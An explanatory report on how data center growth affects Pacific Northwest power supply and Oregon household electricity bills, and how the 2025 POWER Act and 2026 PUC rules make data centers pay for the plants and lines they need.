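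In the draft plan, published in August, the Council recommends that the region add 9,000 MW of renewables, 5,200 MW of storage and 2,100 MW of gas plants by 2032, and save another 1,060 average megawatts through efficiency. The renewables and gas alone come to about 11 GW in roughly five years, while the last 10 GW took a decade to add. The Council expects to adopt a final plan in late 2026 or early 2027.

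To see how data centers affect the need for new resources, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council removed the forecasts with the highest data center growth and ran its model again. The results included almost no new storage, but about as much gas and efficiency as before. So the extra data centers mainly add to the need for storage, while the gas plants are largely a backup for dry years. However, the test still included some data center growth, and an earlier assessment shows that the amount matters. In 2024, the Council found that the power system would be adequate in 2029 with about 2,400 average megawatts of new technology load, provided that the region carried out its existing plan. With 4,000 average megawatts, the system failed all of the Council's adequacy tests.

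Planners worry about building too much as well as too little. In the 1970s, forecasts of rapid growth led Washington's public utilities to start five nuclear plants. The growth didn't come, only one plant ever operated, and the result was one of the largest bond defaults in US history. Congress created the Council in 1980 partly to prevent a repeat.

### Why requests to connect overstate the growth

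Utilities and developers that want to connect a large new load must file a request and wait for engineers to study it. Hamody Hindi, BPA's transmission planning manager, told the governor's advisory committee in May that these requests had reached about 40 GW, including roughly 30 GW for data centers. The entire Pacific Northwest's peak load is about 30 GW, according to his figures in the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 4* (2026).

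A company can file a request without committing to build. A company that needs one site can ask about several, and two developers competing for the same tenant can each file for the full load. Requests also tend to be for the most power a site might ever draw. Hindi acknowledged that BPA had not designed its process for speculative demand on this scale.

Demand forecasts are much lower than the data center requests at BPA. The forecast for Oregon's data centers implies about 1.2 GW of added average demand by 2030, one twenty-fifth of those requests. The comparison is loose because the requests cover several states, are for maximum rather than average power, and extend beyond 2030. But even the Council's figure of about 4 GW for its four states is less than a seventh of the requests.

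Some of the demand is real. In The Dalles, where Google has its Oregon data centers, the load of the Northern Wasco County People's Utility District rose from 90 MW in January 2016 to 277 MW in January 2026, mostly because of data centers. Speculative requests do harm even if nobody builds the projects, because engineers have to study them while serious projects wait.

In November 2025, BPA had 167 large requests to connect new power plants, totaling 61 GW, according to *Dirty Secrets*, a report for the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper (Stone and Gustafson, 2026). Many of these plants will never be built either, so the 61 GW doesn't show that the region will have enough supply.

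In 2024, BPA stopped studying generation requests one at a time in order of arrival and began studying them in groups, starting with the projects that are most ready. Through a wider reform called Grid Access Transformation, it wants to restart its paused queue for transmission service under new rules, plan for loads, plants and lines together instead of responding to each request, and speed up design and construction. These changes add little capacity until new lines are finished.

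### What flexible data centers can do

Data center companies and some utilities reply that the grid is short of power for only a small part of the year. John McFarland, PGE's chief commercial and customer officer, told the advisory committee that the utility's system is truly constrained for about 200 hours a year. If data centers used less grid power in those hours, the region could connect more of them before building new plants. The committee heard about several ways to do this that differ in how long they can last.

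**Emergency curtailment**, in which utilities cut power to new large loads before other customers, would have the largest effect. Sylvan Energy Analytics estimated the outages during a repeat of January 2024 in its baseline scenario, assuming that only projects already in development open by 2030. If utilities shared the shortage equally, every customer would lose power for an average of 19 hours. If they cut off new large loads first, other customers would lose power for about six minutes, and the new large loads for 225 hours, or more than nine days.

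That would protect households, but it is a lot to ask of a company that sells uninterrupted service. Elaine Hart, Sylvan's co-founder, told Samayoa she doubts that enough data centers would volunteer and that it might take legislation, as it did in Texas. Even if utilities cut off every new large load, other customers could still face several hours of outages in the scenario close to E3's forecast, where heating and vehicles drive more of the growth.

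Some companies can **move computing work** to another region instead of stopping it. Google has tested this with the utility in The Dalles, and PGE has worked with Nvidia and the startup Emerald AI to show that data centers can shift computing tasks when the grid is under stress. Moving work for a few hours may cause almost no disruption, but doing so for nine days would require a lot of idle equipment elsewhere. Most of PGE's data centers are also shared buildings where tenants run their own servers, so the landlord may have no control over the work.

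**Customer-paid batteries** are more useful for short peaks. PGE has arranged for Aligned Data Centers to pay for a 31 MW battery that the utility can use to support the grid. If it ran for four hours, it would deliver 124 megawatt-hours, enough to supply a 100 MW data center for about 75 minutes. It could help PGE through a cold morning, and again the next day if there was power to recharge it, but it could not supply a data center through a week of shortage.

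PGE also **freed 80 MW of capacity** on its existing system in a project with the company GridCare, using flexible resources and backup generation. This solves a local problem by letting more customers connect without waiting for new equipment, but it produces no energy in a regional shortage. If the 80 MW goes to a data center that keeps running through a cold spell, the region needs 80 MW more power.

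**Backup generators** are the main equipment already at data centers that can run for days, as long as trucks can deliver fuel. Hindi called this kind of flexibility a critical bridge. A data center could connect before BPA finished a new line and switch to its own generators when the grid was short of power. Sylvan's 225 hours of curtailment would then be spent on generators instead of without service.

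Running data centers on backup diesel engines during a cold spell would make the air dirtier, since many engines would run at once, often in the same few counties. A 50 MW data center would have to generate 11,250 megawatt-hours on site to get through 225 hours. Operators normally run backup engines for tests and short outages, so DEQ would have to decide whether their air permits should allow much longer use. Google told the committee that it was trying to rely less on diesel.

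Data centers have several workable options in a short power shortage, but in a repeat of January 2024 they would mostly have to shut down, move their work or burn fuel. Sylvan Energy Analytics found that even if developers completed all 19 GW of the wind, solar and battery projects they had proposed, new large loads in the baseline scenario would still go without grid power for 168 hours.

### The dispute over gas plants

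This is why E3 recommends new gas plants. Olson and colleagues concluded that gas is the only source of long-lasting backup power that developers can build at scale in the near term. The plants would stand idle for most of the year and run during dry or windless cold spells. In their model, the region could add more than 8 GW of gas by 2035 and still cut emissions to 96% below 1990 levels by 2045. Without new gas, it would need 35–77 GW of storage in 2035, plus more wind and solar, to provide the same backup.

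Stone and Gustafson argue that new plants and pipelines would commit the region to fossil fuels for decades and put state climate targets out of reach. They attribute the push for gas to data centers, and cite developers in Washington who have proposed fossil fuels as their main source of on-site power. The Council's modeling supports only part of this argument, because it showed a need for a similar amount of gas even without the highest data center forecasts. But a plant that supplies a data center all year would burn far more gas than a backup plant of the same size.

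The region's gas pipelines are already reaching capacity in extreme cold, and a new gas plant could take four to five years to build, according to The Daily World. A plant ordered today might not open until 2030 or 2031, and it would need fuel during the same kind of cold that strained the gas system in January 2024. Hart accepts that gas has a role in the near term, but she told Samayoa that it should be a last resort and that building renewables is the best way to keep the plants from running often. Her firm also concluded that the region will eventually need a power source that can run on demand for long periods, whether gas or a cleaner technology. Slower growth would give newer options, such as advanced geothermal plants and batteries that can supply power for days, more time to mature.

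### Oregon's clean electricity law and its gap

Oregon has largely ruled out new gas plants within its borders. Olson and colleagues note that a 2021 law, House Bill 2021, prohibits new gas generators of 25 MW or more. It does not prohibit smaller units, including the backup generators that operators of large data centers favor. Since the grid is regional, gas plants in neighboring states can still supply power to Oregon.

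The law also requires PGE, PacifiCorp (which operates in Oregon as Pacific Power) and independent electricity suppliers to cut emissions from the power they sell in the state, reaching zero by 2040. If a data center connects to PGE, the utility has to meet the new demand and still hit its emissions targets.

The emissions targets do not cover consumer-owned utilities. This mattered less when most of them sold mainly federal hydropower and grew slowly. But a large data center doesn't qualify for BPA's lowest rates, so a cooperative that serves one has to find most of the power elsewhere. It can buy wind or solar power, or buy on the open market, where the electricity may come from gas or coal. Joshua Basofin of Climate Solutions told the advisory committee that emissions can rise in these territories when utilities rely on market purchases instead of new clean sources.

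Much of Oregon's data center growth is in the territory of consumer-owned utilities. Amazon's campuses in Morrow and Umatilla counties are chiefly in Umatilla Electric Cooperative territory, and Google's are in the Northern Wasco district. Christy Splitt of the Oregon Department of Energy told lawmakers that neither HB 2021 nor the POWER Act applies to some of the utilities where many technology loads are emerging, according to the Oregon Legislature. Her colleague Edith Bayer told them that a growing share of the state's electricity sales falls outside HB 2021.

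Lawmakers tried to close the gap in 2023 with a bill that would have required data centers to use clean energy. Amazon lobbied against it and the bill failed, according to Stone and Gustafson. Google has taken a different position, at least in principle. Ellen Zuckerman, who leads its energy market development in the Americas, told the committee that the company wants rules that tie new data centers to clean energy and grid investment. She praised Minnesota, where Google has proposed to support about 1.9 GW of new solar, long-duration batteries and, mostly, wind through an agreement with the utility Xcel. She said Oregon could do more to get transmission lines built, so that companies can bring clean power to their data centers sooner.

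## Have data centers raised Oregon households' electricity bills?

Residential electricity rates at PGE and Pacific Power, Oregon's two largest utilities, are more than 50% higher than they were around 2020. Data centers have probably contributed to the increase at PGE, because they account for nearly all the recent growth in demand on its system. Based on the available figures, the direct cost of serving data centers appears to explain a small part of the increase. Their effect on the price of power across the region could be larger, but nobody has measured it.

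### How much bills have risen

PGE's residential rates rose by 20.7% in January 2024, the utility's largest increase in 20 years. They rose another 5.5% a year later, bringing the average monthly bill to $160, according to OPB's *PGE residential rates to climb 5.5%* (2024). In April 2026 the typical bill rose another $7.97, or 5%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Combined decisions result in higher rates for PGE residential customers* (2026). That put PGE's residential rates nearly 60% above their 2020 level, as Fass (2026) noted in *Why Portland General Electric and Pacific Power customers are getting another rate hike*. Residential rates fell slightly in July, when PGE began charging data centers more under the POWER Act.

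Pacific Power's rates rose by a similar amount. A 9.8% increase in January 2025 left them nearly 50% higher than in 2021, according to OPB's *Pacific Power residential rates to climb 9.8%* (2024). Rates fell slightly in January 2026, bringing the monthly bill for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to about $153, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission. In April, most customers' bills rose by $4.29, according to Samayoa's *Portland General Electric, Pacific Power residential rates to climb Wednesday* (2026).

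| Change in residential rates | PGE | Pacific Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020–2023 | about +18% in total | about +37% in total, 2021–2024 |
| January 2024 | +20.7% | in the figure above |
| January 2025 | +5.5% | +9.8% |
| January 2026 | no increase | −0.7% |
| April 2026 | +5% | +2.9% for most customers |
| July 2026 | −1.3% | no POWER Act change |

The totals in the top row are calculated as the increases needed to reach a rise of about 50% by January 2025, the figure that Philomath News' *State regulators approve more electricity rate hikes for Oregonians in 2025* gives for both utilities. That rise was more than twice the rate of inflation. At constant usage, a PGE household that now pays about $166 a month would have paid about $107 in 2020, or about $59 less.

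Oregon's residential electricity prices have risen faster than the country's but from a lower base. The average price rose from 10.69 cents per kWh in January 2020 to 13.84 cents in January 2024, according to the Oregon Department of Energy's *Forecasted Power Costs*. That is an increase of nearly 30%, compared with 21% nationally. The national average was still higher in January 2024, at 15.45 cents.

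Many households have struggled to keep up with their bills, and OPB reported record disconnections for nonpayment in 2024. Anahí Segovia Rodriguez of the community organization Verde told the governor's advisory committee that utilities' shutoff reports to the PUC showed serious hardship. She said families were choosing between utility bills, rent and food, and that bans on winter shutoffs had reduced disconnections (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5*, 2026). Bob Jenks, director of the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), a nonprofit that represents residential customers, told the same session that badly insulated houses and manufactured homes make the burden worse. Shutoffs are good evidence that people can't pay their bills, but don't explain why the bills went up.

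### How a new customer changes everyone else's rates

A utility has to collect enough from its customers to cover its costs. A large new customer increases both the utility's costs and its sales, and whether other customers' bills rise or fall depends on which increases more.

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), collecting $1 billion. A new data center then buys another 1 TWh a year at the same average rate.

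| | New supply costs $130 per MWh | New supply costs $70 per MWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original costs | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Cost of the added 1 TWh | $130 million | $70 million |
| Average price over 11 TWh | $102.73 | $97.27 |
| Change for existing customers | about $27 million more | about $27 million less |

The bill for a household that uses 900 kWh a month rises or falls by about $2.45 a month. The data center pays the same rate as its neighbors in both cases, but in the expensive case those neighbors pay $27 million of the cost of serving it.

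Supplying a new customer is cheap when a utility has spare capacity in its plants and lines, because the customer helps pay for equipment that already exists. Ferchland and Barrow, who testified for PGE before the PUC, similarly said that growth in large loads could help support investment in the grid. But supply becomes expensive when the utility has to build, and the Northwest has largely used up its old surplus. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises governments on utility policy, told the advisory committee that the danger is greatest when new load is speculative, grows fast or can leave early.

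In practice, data centers don't pay the average rate. Before the 2026 changes, PGE's data centers paid about 8 cents per kWh and its households closer to 20, according to CUB figures in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). The gap doesn't prove a subsidy, because a data center takes power in bulk and uses it steadily, while a neighborhood needs many miles of local wires and a transformer every few houses. But a low rate is less likely to cover the cost of expensive new supply. If the data center in the example paid $80 per MWh (8 cents per kWh), other customers would cover $50 million of the $130 million cost. With the cheaper supply, other customers would gain $10 million.

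The way regulators divide a utility's costs can also raise household bills. The PUC sorts customers into classes and assigns each class a share of what the utility spends. PGE traditionally spread the cost of new plants and lines over all classes, which was reasonable while they all grew at about the same pace. If only one class grows, the others pay part of the cost of its growth.

Data centers can also raise bills through the regional power market, and no utility's rate design can prevent that. Data centers in one utility's territory compete with every other buyer for the same wind farms, transmission capacity and spare power. If they push up the market price, a household can pay more even if its own utility serves no data centers.

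### What drove the increases

For Pacific Power, wildfire is the best-documented cause of higher rates. *Follow-Up Responses from February 4, 2025 Informational Hearing* (Splitt and Kruse, 2025), the Oregon Department of Energy's reply to state senators who asked how much of the latest increases came from fires, gives a breakdown from the company. Pacific Power's general rate case, the PUC's main review of a utility's costs, raised what the company collected from Oregon customers by $139.6 million a year. Of that, $51.8 million was for higher insurance premiums, $14.1 million for premiums it had already paid, and $9.4 million for repairs after the 2020 fires. Together these made up 54% of the increase. Including power costs and other changes that took effect on the same day, the total increase was $178.6 million, and the wildfire share was 42%.

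Splitt and Kruse could not find a similar effect at PGE. The company's insurance costs had risen by only $1.5 million, for wildfire and other reasons. In a separate filing, it was asking for another $29 million for fire prevention, which would raise rates by about 1.1%. PGE attributed its 2025 rate case mainly to capital investment, including two large batteries.

Portland General Electric (2024) told Senator Wyden in a letter that its earlier rate increases, going back to 2020, had "primarily been driven" by the cost of buying power on the open market. That cost had tripled in five years, Philomath News reported from the same letter. PGE's chief executive, Maria Pope, also mentioned rising demand from industrial customers in the letter.

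The rate cases support PGE's account. The Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC) lists approved general rate increases for PGE of 0.5% in May 2022 and 7.3% in January 2024. Residential rates rose by more than 40% between 2020 and 2024, so most of that rise must have come from outside these rate increases. Some came from how the PUC divided costs among customer classes, but much came through separate filings, especially the annual update of power costs.

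The PUC attributed the April 2026 increase to fuel and purchased power, storm damage, local lines, wildfire work and batteries, according to KYKN's *Oregon PUC Approves April 1 Electric Rate Increases for PGE and PacifiCorp* (2026). Charges for energy assistance and efficiency programs have also grown, from $7.60 of a PGE household's monthly bill five years ago to $19.50 now, according to Axios' *Breaking down your PGE bill* (2026). This increase makes up about a fifth of the $59 rise, although some of the money comes back to customers as discounts and insulation.

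None of these official accounts lists data centers as a separate item. Salem Reporter's *Pacific Power, PGE raise residential electricity rates again for Oregon customers* still attributed the increases at both utilities "in large part" to data centers. For Pacific Power, that explanation is hard to reconcile with the wildfire figures.

The effect on PGE customers' bills is harder to judge because the official categories show what the utility bought, not why. A new substation counts as capital investment whether PGE built it for a data center or to replace worn-out equipment. Likewise, PGE may spend more on purchased power because of fuel prices, a dry year on the Columbia or growing demand. The Oregon Department of Energy examined why the power costs forecast by PGE and PacifiCorp roughly doubled or more in 2020–2024. It concluded that load growth explained some but not all of the increase,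 and did not estimate how much.

### The Citizens' Utility Board's case against data centers

The Oregon Citizens’ Utility Board (CUB) has made the most detailed argument that data centers raised PGE's bills. The argument starts with CUB's calculation, in a February brief to the PUC, that data centers were responsible for nearly all of PGE's recent net growth, and that without them demand on its system would have fallen over the past decade (Oregon Citizens’ Utility Board, 2026). PGE's own figures are consistent with this. In February 2025 it told investors that industrial deliveries, which include data centers, had grown by 10.7% in a year, while residential deliveries grew by 0.5% and commercial deliveries shrank by 0.9%.

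CUB also said PGE's data centers added as much load over five years as 400,000 new residents would have, while the utility's territory gained about 61,000 residents, according to OPB's *‘POWER Act’ bill would require Oregon’s large energy users like data centers* (2025).

CUB infers from this that much of what PGE has built recently was for data centers. PGE spread the cost over all customers, so households paid for some of it. CUB's main example is the Hillsboro Reliability Project, a set of transmission lines and substations that cost about $210 million. Jenks said the demand for it came mostly from data centers and high-tech plants such as Intel's, according to OPB's *Utility watchdogs accuse PGE of skirting new law* (2025).

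PGE replied that large transmission and generation projects serve the whole system, so it could not assign them to particular customers. CUB accepted that other customers might get some benefit, but argued that this was no reason to make them pay for lines they would not otherwise have needed.

The growth figures are strong evidence that data centers caused new investment, but weaker evidence about the size of bills, because much of PGE's increase came from higher prices for power it would have had to buy anyway. CUB argues in its brief that residential rates "would not be as high" without the cost shift, but the brief gives no dollar amount.

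PGE collects roughly $3.7 billion a year from its Oregon customers, based on a November 2026 notice in which the Oregon Public Utility Commission says $178.8 million is 4.8% of revenue.

- **The Hillsboro project.** A utility recovers an investment over decades, with a return for its lenders and shareholders. If that costs 10% of the price each year, the project adds $21 million to PGE's annual costs. Spread evenly over all customers, this is a little under $1 a month on a $166 bill.
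- **The July 2026 change in rates.** When the PUC moved growth costs onto data centers, their rates rose by an average of 29% and the average household saved about $1.91 a month, according to E&E News' *Oregon regulators hike power rates for data centers*. That is about 3% of the $59 increase since 2020.
- **Underpriced power.** If serving data centers costs PGE $50 per MWh more than they pay, each TWh costs other customers about $50 million a year, or about $2.20 a month per household. At that rate it would take more than 25 TWh to explain the whole increase, and all the data centers in Oregon used about 14 TWh in 2025.

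The July saving is the closest thing to an official estimate of the cost shift. Quartz (2026) reported that Jenks said the 29% increase confirmed that data centers had not been paying the costs of serving them. That conclusion depends on accepting the PUC's new way of dividing costs, which the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, opposed. CUB, by contrast, wanted the PUC to assign more of the costs to data centers than it did, so the shift would be larger than $1.91 by CUB's method.

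All three calculations leave out data centers' effect on the regional power market. In its May order on PGE's rates, *Order No. 26-154* (2026), the PUC wrote that the burdens very large loads place on other customers, "while difficult to quantify, are nevertheless real." It was referring to loads of 100 MW or more that use up scarce clean power and transmission capacity. PGE buys so much of its power that even a modest effect on market prices could cost households more than the Hillsboro project does.

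One way to estimate the full effect would be to plan PGE's system twice, with and without its large customers, and compare the costs. PUC staff asked for this "but for" analysis in PGE's next long-term plan, and CUB supported them. The commissioners declined, partly because planning cases were already complex and partly because they thought the new method of dividing costs would use more detailed data. That data may be enough for setting rates, but without the analysis the state is unlikely to have a good estimate of the data center share soon.

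### What other states' experience adds

US data center electricity use and residential electricity prices both rose between 2018 and 2024. *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026), from the consulting firm Bates White, charts the two side by side and argues that prices rose for several reasons and that the data center boom coincided with the increase. National totals can't settle whether data centers raised prices, because almost anything that grew in those years would appear to track electricity prices.

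Comparing states is a little more informative. A California State Assembly paper reports that residential bills rose by 5% nationally in the period to October 2025 and by more than 10% in Virginia, Ohio and Illinois, which all have many data centers. But California is also one of the largest data center markets, and its regulator has found no rate increase due to data centers. California's residential prices still rose by 48% between 2020 and 2024, more than in any other state the Oregon Department of Energy mentions, so rates can evidently soar for other reasons. Fires are one of those reasons in California, as in Oregon.

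Virginia, Ohio and Illinois are also a poor guide to Oregon because their utilities buy power differently. All three states are wholly or partly in PJM, a regional market in which utilities pay for future capacity through auctions. When PJM expects a shortage, the auction price rises for all the capacity that utilities need, not only for the part that serves new customers. Oregon has no such auction, and its utilities own many of their plants and buy much of their remaining power under contract, so a shortage raises bills more slowly.

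Data center companies cite places where growth seems to have helped. CloudHQ, a developer, points to Texas, where the total cost of transmission rose between 2015 and 2024 but the inflation-adjusted cost per MWh stayed flat or fell because the lines carried more power. It also cites PG&E, the utility in northern California, which says each additional gigawatt of data center demand may cut customers' bills by 1–2% in the long term. The Texas figures cover only transmission, in a state where developers build quickly, and PG&E's figure is a forecast by a company that would profit from the growth. Still, both examples fit the cheap case in the table above and show that higher bills are not inevitable.

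### Two Oregon utilities with low rates

In Oregon, Robert Echenrode, chief executive of Umatilla Electric Cooperative, showed the advisory committee that the cooperative's investment had grown with the data centers in its territory since about 2012, while its residential rates stayed below wider benchmarks. He called the difference a "data center dividend". The Northern Wasco County People's Utility District, Google's utility in The Dalles, has also kept its rates low even though its load tripled in ten years.

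These records show that data centers don't always make a utility's households pay more. They are weaker evidence that data centers made rates low, because both utilities already had a large cost advantage. Many of Oregon's consumer-owned utilities get nearly all their power from BPA, and federal hydropower costs less than other wholesale power. The Oregon Department of Energy notes that BPA's rates for these utilities generally fell in 2022 and 2023, while PGE's and PacifiCorp's power costs climbed steeply. Consumer-owned utilities also have no shareholders to pay.

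Large data centers don't qualify for this cheap power, so they can't use it up. Under Umatilla Electric's rate schedule for large industrial customers, they have to arrange and pay for their own power supply, and pay a delivery charge toward the cooperative's operations. In the earlier example, the data center pays the full $130 per MWh, so existing customers lose nothing, and they gain if the delivery charge exceeds the cost of delivering the power. Roger Gray, the former head of a group of Northwest cooperatives, told the committee that many local utilities use contracts like this to pass the risks of large loads to the customers who bring them.

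Hydropower probably explains why rates in these places are low, and the contracts explain why they stayed low as the data centers grew. It is uncertain whether the data centers also lowered rates. One could find out by comparing Umatilla Electric's rates before and after 2012 with those of cooperatives that buy the same federal power but have no data centers. Echenrode's benchmarks were broader, so they mix the effect of data centers with the effect of cheap hydropower.

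The dividend may also come partly at other people's expense. When Amazon's campuses buy their own power, they use the same regional market as PGE and Pacific Power. If this raises the market price, Umatilla Electric's members have little exposure to the increase. Households in Portland have more, and the cooperative's contract doesn't protect them.

### The risk of future increases

Both large utilities have asked for more money in 2027. PGE wants 4.8% more revenue overall, which would raise residential rates by nearly 4% and data center rates by nearly 8%, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026). PGE says it needs the money to replace aging equipment, protect the grid from severe weather and carry more clean energy.

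Pacific Power is seeking an average rate increase of 8.6% and says wildfire insurance is the main reason, according to Battaglia (2026), in *Oregonians can comment on a proposed Pacific Power rate increase*. In its *Oregon rate proposal*, the company expects cuts in power costs and other adjustments during 2026 and early 2027 to offset almost all of a 9% increase in residential rates.

Data centers could affect household bills more as their load grows. The PUC expects that load to grow by about 14% a year through 2030, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Oregon’s POWER Act Delivers Lower Rates for Oregon Families and Businesses*. That is much slower than the 36% a year since 2021, but it would still nearly double the load in five years. In the example with expensive supply, adding 1 TWh raised everyone's rates by 2.7%, and adding 5 TWh on the same terms would raise them by 10%.

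New plants and lines may also cost more than existing ones, and customers will be paying for them for decades. If a data center closes or never reaches its planned size, the utility still has to recover what it spent. Its remaining customers could then have to pay for equipment built for demand that has gone or never came, known as a stranded cost. There is little sign of this in Oregon bills so far, since the growth is recent and the large data centers are still running.

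Even if data centers pay everything they owe, household bills are unlikely to fall much, because wildfire insurance, old equipment and the price of power would still push rates up. Jenks told the advisory committee that well-designed rules might slow the increases, but he did not expect data centers to lower anyone's bill.

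## Do Oregon's rules make data centers pay for the power system they need?

Rules the PUC approved in 2026 require new data centers in PGE and Pacific Power territory to pay most of the cost of the plants and lines that serve them, even if they use less power than they reserved. The rules carry out the POWER Act, the 2025 state law on data centers' electricity costs. The Act doesn't apply to consumer-owned utilities, which serve most of Oregon's largest data center campuses. Those utilities can protect their other customers through their own contracts, but the PUC doesn't review those contracts.

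### What the POWER Act requires

The POWER Act, House Bill 3546, applies to any computing facility that "uses or is able to use 20 megawatts or more", including cryptocurrency mines. As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3546* (2025) counted only the power a facility actually used. The final wording also covers, for example, a data center that could draw 60 MW but has installed only enough servers to draw 15 MW. Splitting a campus into smaller buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold. The governor's Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee reports that PUC staff told it a campus counts as one customer if it meets the rules for combining sites.

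For these facilities, the Act has four main requirements:

- The PUC must put them in their own customer class, separate from factories and other businesses.
- Rates must either charge the class in proportion to the cost of serving it or charge each data center for its own costs.
- Each data center must sign a contract for at least ten years and commit to a minimum payment based on the electricity it expects to use.
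- Before approving rates, the PUC must consider whether they could raise other customers' costs or risks, and whether they would make it harder for the utility to meet the state's clean electricity targets.

The PUC sets the minimum payment and must report to lawmakers every two years on how much electricity data centers and other large customers need. *POWER Act Implementation* (Moser and Stevens, 2026), a PUC presentation to the advisory committee, mentions a sunset in 2035. This seems to apply only to the reports, because the Oregon Legislature's *HB 3546 A -A6, -A7 Staff Measure Summary*, written before the bill passed, describes a repeal of "study and reporting requirements" on January 2, 2035. If so, the customer class and contract rules would continue, but lawmakers would stop receiving reports before the first ten-year contracts ended.

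### How PGE's data centers pay for growth

The Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC) first applied the Act to PGE. Order No. 26-154, which concluded case UM 2377 in May 2026, ended PGE's practice of spreading the cost of growth over all its customers.

| Cost | How PGE's data centers now pay |
| --- | --- |
| Local lines and equipment for a new site | A flat charge that recovers the full cost |
| A transmission line that serves only one customer | That customer pays for all of it |
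| Power plants and shared transmission lines for growth | Each customer class pays according to its share of recent growth in peak load |
| Extra fuel and purchased power for growth | Each class pays according to its share of growth in energy use (approved only for 2027 so far) |

The biggest change is the rule for power plants and shared lines, which divides the cost of new ones by each customer class's share of the growth in peak load. Suppose PGE's peak load grows by 100 MW, with data centers adding 80 MW, homes 15 MW and shops 5 MW, and the new plants and lines cost $50 million a year. Data centers would pay $40 million of that, homes $7.5 million and shops $2.5 million. If PGE instead divided the cost by each class's share of the total peak, and data centers made up 15% of it, they would pay only $7.5 million.

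PGE wanted to count only the past three years of growth at first, and eventually ten. All customers would have shared the cost of a new plant again after a decade. The commissioners sided with their staff, the Citizens' Utility Board (CUB) and environmental groups, and kept the cost with the growing customer class until evidence shows that customers are using the system differently.

PGE makes the initial decision about which investments are for growth. CUB doubted that PGE would classify projects like the Hillsboro Reliability Project correctly. It testified that two of the project's substations, Shute and Evergreen, serve no residential customers. PGE replied that the substations serve several customer classes but didn't say which ones. The commissioners decided that they had too little evidence to charge data centers for the substations and told PGE to study who uses them. PGE has to file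 the study with its next general rate case, so households may still be paying for part of the project.

The Alliance of Western Energy Consumers, which represents industrial customers, raised a different objection. It pointed out that PGE often builds lines for data centers that will take years to reach full size. If the formula counted only past growth, it could charge the wrong customers in the meantime. The PUC therefore included the growth that PGE forecasts for the year ahead. This should reduce the problem, but it makes the result depend on a forecast.

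PGE testified that growth had brought in $40.8 million in revenue for fuel and purchased power, about $12.4 million less than the power costs that growth caused. This is direct evidence of a cost shift, though a small one, equal to about 0.3% of what PGE collects in a year. The PUC approved PGE's formula only for 2027 because the utility proposed it too late in the case for other parties to check how it would work over several years.

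#### The surcharge and special contracts

Data centers that reserve 100 MW or more also pay a surcharge of one cent per kWh. It funds insulation, home repairs and small-scale energy projects for households that struggle with their bills. The commissioners meant it to offset some of the effect of very large loads on regional power costs. PGE's data centers use about 79% of their maximum demand on average. At that level of use, a data center that reserved 100 MW would pay a surcharge of about $6.9 million a year, while one that reserved 99 MW would pay no surcharge. PGE, Amazon and the Data Center Coalition all opposed the surcharge.

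The PUC also told PGE to make new data centers wait in a queue until the utility can serve them reliably without missing the state's emissions targets. A data center can move ahead by signing a special contract to pay the full cost of a particular power source, or by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is short of power.

Special contracts could raise other customers' bills if data centers bought up the cheapest wind and solar projects. The PUC's guidance therefore favors projects that utilities have already passed over, power plants at the data center, and geothermal energy. The PUC can approve other sources case by case.

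#### The new rates

PGE's new rates took effect on July 8, 2026, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers* (2026).

| PGE customers | Average change in rates |
| --- | --- |
| Data centers | +29% |
| Households | −1.3% |
| Commercial customers | −2.1% |
| Other industrial customers | −1.4% |

The increase would raise data centers' rate from the 8 cents per kWh that Samayoa reported to a little over 10 cents. The changes divided the same costs differently and left PGE's total approved revenue unchanged, so they show the effect of the new method before PGE adds the next round of plants and lines.

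The Data Center Coalition asked the PUC to reconsider its order. By mid-September the commissioners had rejected part of that request, and CUB expected the coalition to go to the Oregon Court of Appeals, according to Oregon CUB's *Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections*.

### What happens if a data center uses half of what it reserved

Under a take-or-pay rule, data centers served by PGE have to pay for at least 90% of the generation and transmission capacity they reserve, even if they use less. PGE and the Data Center Coalition had argued for 80%.

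Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW but its demand never goes above 50 MW, and capacity costs $150,000 per MW each year. (The price is only for illustration.)

| | No minimum | 80% minimum | 90% minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity the data center pays for | 50 MW | 80 MW | 90 MW |
| Its annual payment | $7.5 million | $12 million | $13.5 million |
| Annual cost left over | $7.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

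The data center also pays the flat charge for its local lines, but it doesn't pay for electricity it never uses. Other customers may not lose the whole $1.5 million, because PGE can use the spare capacity to serve them or sell power from it.

That possibility is why the PUC did not require 100%. Since data centers use about 79% of their maximum demand on average, other customers can sometimes use the remaining capacity. But that capacity may not be available when they need it, so the commissioners chose 90%, halfway between 80% and 100%.

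Bigger data centers must sign longer contracts. The term is 10 years for a 20 MW data center and rises by a year for each additional 10 MW, up to 30 years at 220 MW. The 100 MW customer in the example would sign for 18 years and commit to at least $243 million in capacity payments.

A high minimum gives companies a reason to reserve too little, so the PUC added a penalty for exceeding the reservation. For each hour of excess demand, a data center pays four times the normal transmission rate and one and a half times the generation rate. The penalty also discourages companies from reserving 99 MW to avoid the surcharge and then using more.

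### What other customers still risk

A data center that leaves early must pay an exit fee. The fee includes the minimum charges for generation and transmission for the rest of the contract or for three years, whichever is more, plus the remaining value of the local equipment PGE built for the data center. If the customer in the example left after eight years, it would owe $135 million plus the remaining value of the equipment. PGE would refund some or all of the fee if another customer took over the capacity within three years.

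The larger gap arises when a contract ends normally. PUC staff estimated that the equipment for large customers lasts 50 to 70 years, much longer than an 18-year contract. They cited a transmission cost of $26 million for a 20 MW load, or $130 million for 100 MW at the same rate. If PGE spread that $130 million evenly over 50 years, about $83 million would remain after 18 years. Renewals last ten years, but the data center does not have to renew.

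Other data centers would probably pay the $83 million first, because the PUC's formula assigns the costs of growth to their customer class. A new data center might also take over the site. Households would be at greater risk if the whole industry shrank at once, because nobody would want the capacity and few data centers would remain to pay for it.

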